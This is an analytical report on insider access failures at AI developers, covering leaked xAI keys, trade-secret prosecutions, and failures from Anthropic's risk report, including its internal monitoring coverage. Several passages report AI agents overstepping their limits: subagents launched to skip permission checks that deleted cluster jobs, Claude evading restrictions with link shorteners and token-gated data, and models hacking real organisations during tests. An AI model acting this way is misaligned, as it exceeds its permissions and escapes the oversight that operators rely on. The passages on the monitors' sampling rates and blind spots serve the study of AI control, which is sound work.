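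Settling what happened in May would require a log showing the exact text before and after the edit, when it was made, which account made it, and how it got past review. Login records would also have to show whether the account holder was the person using the account. These records would identify who made the edit, but not necessarily who wanted it. A message requesting the change would be strong evidence of an order, but the absence of one would prove little, because an executive can ask in person. Critics would not trust a log that the editor or the company's owner could alter, so an outside examiner would have to see a protected copy and interview the people involved. xAI said it had investigated thoroughly, but its public statement included none of these records.

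In July 2025, after xAI announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, a group of House Democrats asked the Defense Department whether Musk could "unilaterally access, modify, or influence" the version of Grok that the department would use. This narrower question would be easier to answer than one about his intentions, because someone could answer it from a list of permissions and a test of whether they work as described. The same test on the public version of Grok would show whether he could have made the May edit alone, though not whether he did.

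### Two leaked keys

Staff used their access to make the prompt edits, but in two other cases in 2025, someone with access leaked a key by accident. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, reported on 1 May that a member of xAI's technical staff had left an API key in a public GitHub repository. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for exposed keys, found that the key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models. Some were unreleased versions of Grok, and others appeared to have been trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla, two of Musk's other companies.

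GitGuardian alerted the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The team told it to file a report through the company's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. The repository disappeared a few hours later. The first warning had apparently reached only the employee who made the mistake, so it did nothing to limit the access.

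A second report by KrebsOnSecurity (2025) concerned Marko Elez, an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the US government cost-cutting body associated with Musk. On 13 July he published a script containing an xAI key that gave access to at least 52 models. Philippe Caturegli, a security consultant, warned him by email, and the repository containing the script soon disappeared. But Caturegli said the key still worked when the report came out the next day.

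Elez had worked for several of Musk's companies before joining DOGE, but the report does not say that he was on xAI's staff or why he had the key, so he may not have been an insider in the strict sense. The report calls the first leaker a DOGE employee, while the May article describes him as a member of xAI's technical staff, though he could have been both.

Deleting the repository in July did not end the access, because only xAI could cancel the key. An expiry date would have limited the access even if nobody read the warnings. With a 30-day limit, the first key would have stopped working by 1 April at the latest, a month before xAI's security team heard about the leak.

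Both keys also gave broad access. Much of it was probably unnecessary, since one person's current work is unlikely to require 60 models, including one apparently built for SpaceX and another called "tweet-rejector". The July key gave access to a model that xAI had created only four days before the leak. Either xAI had just issued the key, or the key covered new models automatically. In the second case, whoever approved the key had also approved access to models that did not yet exist.

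Neither report describes anyone misusing the keys. Caturegli said there was no indication that the first key exposed government or user data, though models trained on private data might reveal some of it.

These cases are weak evidence about whether xAI is worse than its competitors. Grok replies in public on X, where thousands of people can compare its answers, and for part of 2025 they could also read its prompt. A similar edit to a chatbot that answers in private might go unnoticed, especially if it changed only a few answers. People outside xAI also don't know how many staff could edit the prompt or how many edits they made, so the two admitted breaches aren't enough to calculate a failure rate. They are better evidence that review rules can be bypassed. By xAI's own account, it had such a rule in May 2025, but someone was still able to change what Grok told the public without a review.

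## Court cases against staff accused of theft or spying

xAI's public accounts of its prompt edits did not name the employees who made them. Court papers are usually more specific, because prosecutors have to identify the accused and set out dates, files and methods. Until a judge or jury accepts those details, they are only one side's account. One case that has reached a verdict is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer whom a San Francisco jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets.

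### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to help develop software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. The job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software that coordinates it and the models that run on it, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, a summary of the first indictment. He needed some of this information, since an engineer can't write software that spreads work over thousands of chips without knowing how the chips behave. But he may not have needed everything he took, which included trade secrets about Google's custom networking card.

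The indictment alleged that he uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied data from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Prosecutors said that this evaded Google's data loss prevention systems, which are meant to detect confidential material leaving the network. Such software often identifies a protected file by its name, label or format, and a pasted copy may have none of these. Using Google's own cloud service may also have helped, because an upload there presumably stands out less on Google's network than an upload to a competitor's service. Prosecutors initially counted more than 500 files. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan* later put the number at more than 1,000.

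About three weeks after the alleged first upload, Ding received emails offering him the job of chief technology officer at a young Chinese company. From October 2022 he spent almost five months in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for the company. By the end of May 2023 he had founded a company of his own. A document about that company contained the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform. In December 2023, while he was in China, he allegedly let another Google employee scan his badge at an office entrance so that he would seem to be at work. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* describes trial evidence that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

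Ding's second job seems to have exposed him. In the days after he resigned, Google learned that he had appeared at a Beijing conference as his company's chief executive, and FBI agents arrived at his home with a search warrant in January, according to Mugglehead's *Engineer charged with stealing Google's AI secrets for China, arrested in California*. By then, about 19 months had passed since his first upload, and almost eight since the year-long run of uploads ended. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says Google detected the theft. Even if Google's software flagged some of the copying, Ding was still able to finish.

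The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. For economic espionage, prosecutors also had to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Their evidence included his application to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he planned to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. But he applied in late 2023, months after the period in which the jury found he had stolen the files.

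In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding on the espionage counts. He ruled that no rational jury could have found beyond a reasonable doubt that Ding had the required knowledge or intent between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding's known partners during that period were companies rather than the Chinese state. The seven theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

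On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years, but the standard range for his case was zero to six months. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge exceeded this range because he thought it did not fully reflect the theft's seriousness. A prison term this short probably does little to deter someone who hopes to raise millions with stolen designs.

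### Copying that security software caught

xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its former engineers, in August 2025. Its complaint alleged that he had copied confidential files about Grok to storage under his own control shortly before leaving for a job at OpenAI. By xAI's account, it found the copying within weeks, when staff reviewed logs from its security software. A federal judge granted a temporary restraining order against Li in September 2025. Judges grant such orders on a preliminary view of the evidence, so this one did not establish that the allegations were true. In a civil suit, xAI also has to show only that its account is more likely than not, a much lower standard than the one prosecutors had to meet against Ding.

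In February 2026, federal prosecutors charged Samaneh Ghandali, a former Google engineer, along with her sister and husband. They alleged that she had sent hundreds of Google files, including trade secrets about processors, to an outside messaging platform. Google's security systems detected her activity, and the company revoked her access in August 2023. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants later photographed computer screens, which leaves no file transfer for software to detect.

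Google cut off Ghandali's access only about three months after Ding's uploads ended. Google may have improved its monitoring in that time, but the difference in detection could also be due to their methods. Ghandali allegedly sent files directly to an outside service, while Ding turned his into new documents before uploading them.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in an executive meeting room in San Francisco. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the television. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer on OpenAI's product team, on 9 October. According to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*, the indictment of 27 October charges him with intercepting oral communications, but not with espionage or theft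 of trade secrets. He has pleaded not guilty, and the prosecutors' claims about his conduct remain unproven.

Alfozan had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors said he had no authority to enter the room, which only executives and their assistants could book, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026), though a booking rule does not physically keep anyone out. The room had no camera in September, so no footage exists of anyone planting the recorder. OpenAI then installed one, which allegedly filmed Alfozan on 5 October entering the room and looking behind the television. That day, security staff found a similar device, along with his wallet and identity card, in a bag he had left in another room, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*.

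Prosecutors also cite questions to a chatbot about how to build, hide and remotely access a recorder. Some of the questions included the unique network address of the device that OpenAI found, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*. The address is strong evidence that whoever typed the questions had handled that recorder. However, the chatbot account was associated with Alfozan's wife, so prosecutors still have to show that he typed the questions.

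It is unclear how long the recording went on. The Justice Department dated the installation to around 28 September, two days before the discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. But in a filing on 23 November, prosecutors said that Alfozan's computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. The chatbot questions date from 24 to 30 September, so at least some of the recordings predate them. The older recordings may have come from another device or an earlier version of this one. Either way, someone had been recording at OpenAI for weeks before the security team found anything.

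OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" so far that the employee had inappropriately accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That statement does not cover conversations about future products or partnerships, which a hidden microphone can record without leaving an entry in any file log. Prosecutors' later claims are consistent with OpenAI's statement. They said that many of the recordings involved possible trade secrets and that the employee's phone held a photograph of a confidential document about a "strategic partnership".

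The evidence of spying for a state is much weaker. Prosecutors say Alfozan communicated often with people affiliated with the Saudi government, and his lawyer says he has no covert ties to it. In mid-November, prosecutors acknowledged that they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage or trade-secret theft. By 24 November, a prosecutor had told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

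At that hearing, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." He ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. Prosecutors had opposed bail mainly because they feared Alfozan would flee, and Tse did not rule on whether Alfozan planted the recorder. The court has set the trial for 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

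### Searching with an internal assistant

Prosecutors say that Alfozan used OpenAI's own software to learn where and when to listen. Between 17 August and 16 September, he allegedly asked an AI productivity tool about meeting rooms and where outside partners met OpenAI staff, and requested a list of the day's meetings in a particular room. According to NDTV, a court filing also alleges that he used an employee AI tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

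Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, identifies the tool as Codex. It describes repeated questions about OpenAI's meetings with Saudi Arabia's communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. After ministry officials visited OpenAI on 9 September, the engineer allegedly tried to find out more about the meeting, including from related Slack messages.

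Some of these questions could have an innocent explanation. The Saudi communications minister visited San Francisco that month and attended a round table that Alfozan hosted, so Alfozan had a reason to be curious about the minister's other meetings. A request for one room's schedule for the day is harder to explain that way if, as prosecutors allege, Alfozan had no authority to attend meetings there.

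The reported allegations do not include a claim that the tool showed him anything he lacked permission to read. An assistant that respects permissions can still make excess access more dangerous, because it removes the work of finding things. Suppose an employee can open 50,000 internal documents, of which 25 concern a planned partnership. Someone who skims one document a minute at random for 40 hours will read 2,400 of them and find only one or two of the 25. With a good assistant, the same person might find most of them in an afternoon. Keyword search also makes them easier to find, but it works best for people who know the name of the project or the partner, while an assistant can answer a question from someone who knows neither.

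It can also combine information from separate documents. A travel booking, a calendar entry and a message about catering may each look harmless, and the people who made them visible to the whole company probably had good reasons. Together they can reveal which executive is meeting which minister, and in which room. An access review that checks the sensitivity of each document separately will miss this, because no single document contains the sensitive fact.

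AI assistants that can search a company's files raise the risk from access that administrators granted long ago. An administrator who gave all engineers wide reading rights in 2022 may have reasonably assumed that few would ever find the sensitive pages. When the company later introduces an assistant, each grant becomes more likely to be misused, although no administrator has approved anything new. Code is also more exposed, since AI agents can now search a shared repository that was once too dense for most intruders to get through.

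Assistants also create evidence. A person who questions one may leave a written record of what they wanted to know, rather than just the trail of opened files that browsing folders would leave. Prosecutors have cited Alfozan's alleged questions by date. But the last reported question about rooms came two weeks before a physical sweep found the recorder, and no published account suggests that the questions had raised an alarm.

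### The cases side by side

| Case and status | Access held | Did the job need it? | Method | Time to detection | What detected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google: convicted of theft, appealing | Files on data-centre hardware and software | Partly | Pasted text into notes, uploaded them as PDFs | About 19 months | News of his role at a Chinese company |
| Li, xAI: alleged in a civil suit | Files about Grok | Probably in part | Copied files to his own storage | Weeks | Review of security logs |
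| Ghandali, Google: alleged in a criminal case | Files on processors | Unclear | Sent files to an outside messaging platform | Unclear; access revoked August 2023 | Google's security systems |
| Alfozan, OpenAI: alleged, awaiting trial | Internal documents through an AI tool; no authority to enter the room | Unlikely for executives' travel and meetings | Hidden recorder | Two days after the alleged installation, but probably weeks after recording began | Physical security sweep |

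Narrower access would not have prevented all of this. Ding helped build the software for Google's data centres, so he could have copied much of what he worked on even under the strictest least-privilege rules, though they might have kept him from seeing some of the hardware documents. In Alfozan's case, OpenAI had already restricted the room, but enforcement was weak. Narrower reading rights might still have made it harder for him to learn who was meeting there.

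### Misuse that never reaches court

These cases can't show how common insider misuse is. For a misuse to appear in court records, someone has to detect it, the developer has to report it or sue, and in a criminal case prosecutors have to bring charges. Suppose that developers detect half of all misuses and take 40% of those to the authorities or a court, and that half of these lead to a public case. One misuse in ten then becomes public, so four cases imply about 40 misuses. If the three rates are instead 10%, 20% and 25%, only one misuse in 200 becomes public, and four cases imply about 800. No one outside the developers knows which set of rates is closer to the truth, and the developers themselves can only guess at the detection rate.

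Because court cases include only misuse that was discovered, they can also make detection seem faster than it is. If a developer discovers five thefts after two months each and never discovers another five, the recorded cases suggest that detection takes two months. Ding's 19 months may look unusually long only because better-hidden thefts are missing from the comparison.

Prosecutors also choose which cases to pursue. The Justice Department coordinated the Ding prosecution through its Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which works partly to keep critical technology from authoritarian regimes. An engineer who took the same files to a start-up in California might have faced a civil suit or nothing at all. The defendants' foreign ties therefore partly reflect which cases the government pursues, and are poor evidence that foreign-born staff misuse access more often than their colleagues. Alfozan's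 first lawyer, William Pernik, objected to the attention paid to his client's origins, saying that "where someone was born is not evidence of anything", according to The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026).

Court records can also overstate misuse, because they include people whom prosecutors wrongly accused or charged with more than they did. Anyone counting AI espionage cases after Ding's trial would have included his, then had to remove it seven months later.

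Some kinds of misuse rarely lead to a court case. In a theft case, prosecutors can show a jury the stolen files and identify a rival or foreign company that might profit from them. There may be no such evidence when an employee reads a colleague's messages or runs an unreleased model with its filters off out of curiosity. The developer can dismiss the employee quietly and avoid explaining publicly how they got access. Outsiders then learn of the episode only if the developer discloses it or someone leaks it.

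## Access failures that developers reported in their own systems

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, is the most detailed of the developers' own disclosures. It is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July. Anthropic wrote it mainly to estimate how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe, but the report also describes several occasions when people or programs had access that nobody seems to have intended them to have.

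### Eleven months without biological filters

The largest failure was on Anthropic's contractor platforms, which ran without biological filters from May 2025 to April 2026. The filters are classifiers, programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones. The Next Web reported that around 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges in that time, or roughly 2,700 each on average. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with a model, which gave them far more freedom than scoring a fixed set of answers would have.

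Neither The Next Web nor *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's review of the report, names anyone who allowed this gap, and it may never have been approved. The gap came from an internal-use flag, a setting that changes how a system treats certain traffic. One engineer could create such a flag so that staff can test models without interruption, and another could later connect a contractor platform to the same route because it already works.

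Anthropic had once planned much more careful vetting. Its web page recording changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) still includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 to relax safeguards for selected partners. To make up for the weaker safeguards, the company would first assess how trustworthy a partner was and whether its purpose was beneficial. Instead, Anthropic left the vetting to the vendors, many of which had screening that could not have stopped even the less capable attackers it worries about. In a footnote, the company concedes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them.

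The gap escaped notice partly because the same flag switched off the logging. Classifiers normally record suspect conversations for staff to review. Here there were no records, just as there would have been if the classifiers were running and nobody had asked about weapons. Anthropic now writes that its previous risk report, published in February, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anyone who had thought to test the platform could have found the fault in minutes by typing a forbidden question into a contractor's account.

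After learning of the failure, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read everything that people had typed on the platforms during those months. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which contractors deliberately try to get harmful answers so that Anthropic can fix the weaknesses they find. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

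This is decent evidence about ordinary contractors but weaker evidence about the people best placed to do harm. In a footnote, Anthropic singles out red-teaming as the job that would have suited an attacker, because red-teamers are supposed to ask dangerous questions. Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Even if all 30 were innocent, a sample that size could plausibly have missed as many as 35 cases of misuse among the 378. According to The Next Web, staff read none of the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams. Most of those were presumably safety tests, but they are the transcripts that would show an employee misusing a model.

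Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real risk of an attack, partly because the conversations were mostly short. It reasons that a model gives meaningful help with a biological weapon only over weeks of repeated use. Short conversations don't rule out such use, since one person can hold hundreds of them. The newsletter writer thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also doubts that weeks of use are necessary. Someone who has solved every problem except one might need only a single good answer. Still, people trying to build such weapons are extremely rare, so Anthropic is probably right that the gap caused no harm.

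The company nevertheless corrected its earlier estimate. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had rated the risk from its models as very low. Anthropic now says that the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon was low at that time, one step higher, because the February estimate left out a route that 50,000 people were using. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". It also raised its rating for models acting against their developers' wishes from very low to low, but that was because of incidents in hacking tests.

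### The contractors' API key

The April 2026 tip about contractors with an unauthorised API key concerned the same platforms. For several weeks, the contractors could use models outside their assigned work. For roughly two of those weeks, the models included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable, and its biological filters were not blocking anything. Anthropic contained the misuse within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the access route the same day.

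Anthropic responded to the tip in ninety minutes, which is fast, but the access to Mythos Preview lasted two weeks. Almost all of that time passed before the tip, when Anthropic did not know that anything was wrong, so an instant response would have shortened the access by less than half a percent. An outsider was also the first to notice xAI's leaked keys.

If the route was open for several weeks and Mythos Preview was on it for only two, the contractors may have had the key before the model was added. Whoever added the model to the platform would then have given them access to it without knowing about them. xAI's July key, which gave access to a model only four days old, may have worked the same way.

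Anthropic reviewed the contractors' usage logs and considers the risk low. thezvi agrees that a weapons project is unlikely and worries more about distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. The facts are also consistent with a few people wanting a better model than their job provided. Since May 2025, Anthropic has excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard is meant to stop, but there is little sign that these contractors were sophisticated.

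Bloomberg also reported an incident at an Anthropic vendor in April 2026. The month and setting match, so it may well be the same incident. But neither The Next Web nor *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* connects the two, and Anthropic used enough vendors that there could have been two separate incidents. Adding them together in a count of insider cases at Anthropic could therefore count one incident twice.

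### Agents outside the logs

A third failure in the report began with an Anthropic employee rather than outside contractors with a vendor's access. The employee, apparently trying to get ordinary work done, gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log this employee's use of AI or cover it with automated monitoring.

The agent started further agents to help with the task. Because of outdated instructions, it launched them with a setting that skips permission checks, and Anthropic was not monitoring them. One of them deleted a large number of jobs running on the cluster. Staff discovered the agents because the jobs had disappeared.

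Anthropic believes that the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but says it can't confirm this because it has no record of what the agent was doing. If the agent had copied files and left the jobs alone, staff might never have learned that it was there.

This could have happened without any one person making a reckless decision. The employee's AI use was unlogged, perhaps for a good reason such as confidentiality. The employee had access to the cluster, probably because the work required it. The instructions may have been harmless when they were written. An access review of the cluster permission alone would have missed the combination.

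Anthropic says it has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. But in August its monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of the sensitive clusters. If exemptions tend to go to people doing the most confidential work, the least monitored staff may also have the most valuable access.

### How much of the staff's AI use Anthropic checks

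The report gives unusually exact figures for the monitoring that does exist. Most of it happens after the fact. One of Anthropic's models reads a share of what employees and their agents have done and flags anything suspicious. The share depends on the type of traffic, as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* sets out:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output with visible reasoning, from common agent software | The model's output | All |
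| Output with visible reasoning and signs of tool use | The model's output | 5% |
| Actions with possible real effects, from common coding agents | The request and the output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | The request and the output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | The request and the output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Suppose that an agent takes ten harmful steps and the monitor picks each step independently. At a 25% sampling rate, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one of them. At 0.2%, the chance is 2%, rising to 18% if the agent takes 100 harmful steps. The true chance is higher where two monitors overlap, because the one that reads requests also checks whatever the other has flagged. But all the hacking-test incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misbehaving models happened in traffic it sampled at 0.2%.

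After a harmful step is read, a second stage filters out false alarms before anything reaches a person. According to thezvi, this stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Researchers then read about 50 agent sessions a week by hand. Some filter is necessary because a company can't ask people to read millions of transcripts, but each stage lowers the chance that a real case reaches anyone.

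Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. It describes them only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat the system and found several new weaknesses, all less severe than those Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic has fixed some of the new ones.

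The monitoring is also aimed mainly at models, and only indirectly at employees. It checks for behavior such as a model deceiving its user, sabotaging the task or seriously violating the user's intent. If an employee tells an agent to gather documents on a colleague's secret project, the employee is the user, so an agent that obeys does none of these things. The monitoring also covers actions that weaken Anthropic's security, which would include some theft. It is less likely to catch a person who uses their own access, through an agent, for an improper purpose.

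One goal in Anthropic's safety policy is to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. Shortly after the report came out, Anthropic wrote that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its strongest models. This is a real improvement on the figures in the table, but outsiders can't tell which uses remain unmonitored or whether the exempt employees are still exempt.

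### When software acts with a person's access

The deleted jobs show that an agent can use an employee's access to do something the employee never intended. The same thing happened in different ways in two cases at other developers.

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta followed wrong advice from an AI tool and made a change that exposed data to colleagues who were not approved to see it. They could open the data for almost two hours. Restricting the tool's permissions would not have prevented this, because the engineer had the authority to make the change. A second person who understood the change might have prevented it, but only by checking it themselves instead of asking the same tool.

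By the usual categories, the engineer was careless or misled, and the colleagues who could see the data had done nothing. Whether the exposure did any harm depends on whether any of them opened the data, which only access logs could show. Two hours is short compared with eleven months, but it is long enough to copy a lot of data.

At OpenAI, an internal agent explored machines using the permissions of the employee who owned it. Inherited permissions are convenient because the employee does not have to request new access and the agent can do whatever the employee can.

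Such an agent, like an assistant that searches a company's files, increases the risk from access that people already had but didn't need. An engineer who is allowed to log in to 200 machines but normally uses five has no reason to visit the other 195, but an agent with the same access might try all 200 in a few minutes while looking for a way to finish its task.

Agents may also treat a restriction as an obstacle to the task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and others in which it used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. Employees sometimes get around restrictions for the same reason, as the workarounds collected by Sinclair and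 Smith show, but they usually know they are breaking a rule and may worry about their jobs.

Inherited permissions also make misuse harder to attribute. If an agent logs in as its owner, the record shows the owner's name, and investigators need a separate log of the agent's instructions to find out who decided what. Without that log, employees may be blamed for an agent's mistakes or can blame the agent for their own misuse. Anthropic had no such log for the agent that deleted the jobs, so it can only say what it believes happened. Giving each agent its own identity, with only the access its task requires, would reduce excess access and make actions easier to attribute. However, staff would again have to wait for permission, a delay they avoid by lending agents their own access.

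### How far to believe a company about itself

Nobody outside Anthropic could have discovered most of these failures. Outsiders can't see that a contractor platform is missing a filter or that an agent on a private cluster is unmonitored, so the company's own account of such failures is often the only one available.

The eleven-month gap almost certainly existed, since Anthropic had little reason to invent something that embarrasses it. Its conclusion that the gap did no harm is less believable, because it had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion and ran the review itself. Anthropic chose the model that searched the transcripts and decided how many of the flagged ones staff would read. To its credit, its figures let others criticise the review, but nobody independent has repeated it.

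A company that reports its own failures also chooses which ones to leave out. Before publication, Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it whether the draft section on misbehaving models was misleading. After 24 minutes, the model wrote that the section was candid and largely faithful. It also objected that Anthropic had entirely removed one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave, and wrote that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but kept the incident secret. A review by the company's own product is a poor substitute for an independent one, but this one did at least reveal that an incident was missing.

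Other omissions may be justified. In its October post, Anthropic did not name the organisations whose systems Claude had affected, partly at their request and partly because the details could expose weaknesses in their systems. Without those details, readers have to trust Anthropic's judgement that the cases were minor.

Even a complete account can cover only what the company has looked for. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had hacked real organisations during tests. According to thezvi, it found them only through a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and types of test its review of 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could now say that these three incidents were the only ones. The same questions apply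 to access failures. A count of incidents means little unless the company also says where it searched and how likely its search was to find them.

This makes comparisons between developers unreliable. A company that keeps thorough logs, searches them and publishes the results will report more failures than a company that does none of these things, even if its access rules are much better. The Next Web wrote that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The rivals may have no such gaps, but it is at least as likely that they have not looked for them or have not disclosed them. If customers and politicians punish a company for disclosing its failures, other companies will learn not to disclose theirs.

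Anthropic says it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps, and its own July review shows that one company's disclosure can prompt another to check. thezvi thought slightly better of the company afterward, on the condition that it was not silently leaving out the worst failures, which is hard for outsiders to verify.

Independent reviewers can check part of what a developer reports. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined one section of the February report using non-public material and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. But that section was about AI speeding up research, and the February report did not identify the contractor platforms as a risk anywhere. A reviewer who reads only a company's own documents is unlikely to find risks the company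 has overlooked. The METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system was in a better position, because a test can reveal a weakness that nobody at the company has written down.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has had the power to request an outside review of these reports. It did not request one for the August report.

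## How administrators grant and review access in practice

Most research on how administrators handle access comes from outside AI developers. Researchers have interviewed staff at universities and non-profit organisations, collected cases from online forums for server administrators, and given students mock access reviews to complete. These studies cover how administrators make routine decisions, such as when a colleague needs to open a folder. Incident reports from AI companies mostly leave this out.

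### Deciding without knowing who needs what

Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2009), in *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management*, interviewed 13 people who managed access at two universities and three non-profit organisations. Eight of the 11 interviews were about doors opened by swipe cards, keys or key codes, and three were about file systems. The researchers recruited people through existing contacts and interviewed nobody at a profit-making company. The interviews show how problems arise, but the sample is too small to show how common they are.

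Usually, one person knows who should have access and another can change it. The head of a laboratory, for example, knows who works there but can't see the list of people whose cards open the door, while the administrator who can edit that list may not know whether a name still belongs on it. Bauer and colleagues concluded that administrators often don't understand their organisation's intentions well enough to apply least privilege accurately.

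Administrators often learned of staff changes late or not at all, and six of the 13 described cases in which nobody had told them. One of the six, whom the researchers call Ralf, ran the network at a non-profit with about 1,200 employees. When he closed the account of someone who had left, the department sometimes complained because a replacement was already using it. Ralf worried that the former employee might still know the password and be using the account too.

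Access that outlasts a job has contributed to serious losses. Bauer and colleagues cite a study of 49 insider attacks in which 59% of the attackers were former employees and 43% still had authorised access at the time. They also cite the French bank Société Générale, which reported a $7.2 billion trading loss in 2008. An employee had moved from monitoring trades to making them, and access left over from his old job helped him trade far beyond the bank's limits. Studies of attacks leave out people who kept old access and did nothing with it, so they can't show how risky a forgotten account is.

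Narrow grants can also be more work for the administrator than broad ones. Ralf gave each user a private folder and each project group a shared one. Sometimes two people wanted a folder that the rest of their group couldn't open. He told them he would set up one such folder but didn't want to set up five, because exceptions are hard to manage and easy to forget. If he refused, the two might leave their files where the whole group could read them.

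Four of the administrators tried to ban all exceptions. One of them kept his access system free of exceptions by giving security guards a separate list of people they could let into certain rooms. The rooms stayed usable and the guards could spot odd behaviour, but anyone who reviewed only the access system would have missed the people on the guards' list.

Most of the administrators worked with others who could make the same changes, which made it hard to know what the current rules were. Ralf asked his colleagues to report every change to him, and said his memory was the most complete documentation the organisation had. Fred, who managed files for a university department alongside about ten people who could make the same changes, had given up keeping track. He checked only that a request did not conflict with the university's fairly loose general policy.

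Administrators kept evidence of who had asked for each change, usually the email request, because they expected to be blamed if something went wrong. The email protects the administrator in a dispute, but it doesn't show whether the person given access needed it or still does.

### How a complaint becomes too broad a grant

A different problem arises when software refuses someone who should have access and nobody knows why. In *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017) studied how administrators fixed such refusals in 486 real cases. The cases came from online forums and mailing lists, and in 38.1% of them the fix granted more access than it should have, according to Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023) in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*.

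People post on a forum when they are stuck, so the sample leaves out easy problems that administrators solved quickly and correctly. The share across all refusals is probably lower, but the hard cases still show how the mistake happens.

*Multiview*, by Shen, Shan and Zhou, gives an example adapted from a real case. Alice, a graduate student volunteering to help with applications, needs to read the ones from 2021. The web server refuses her because only members of the staff group may open the applications folder, so she complains to the administrator.

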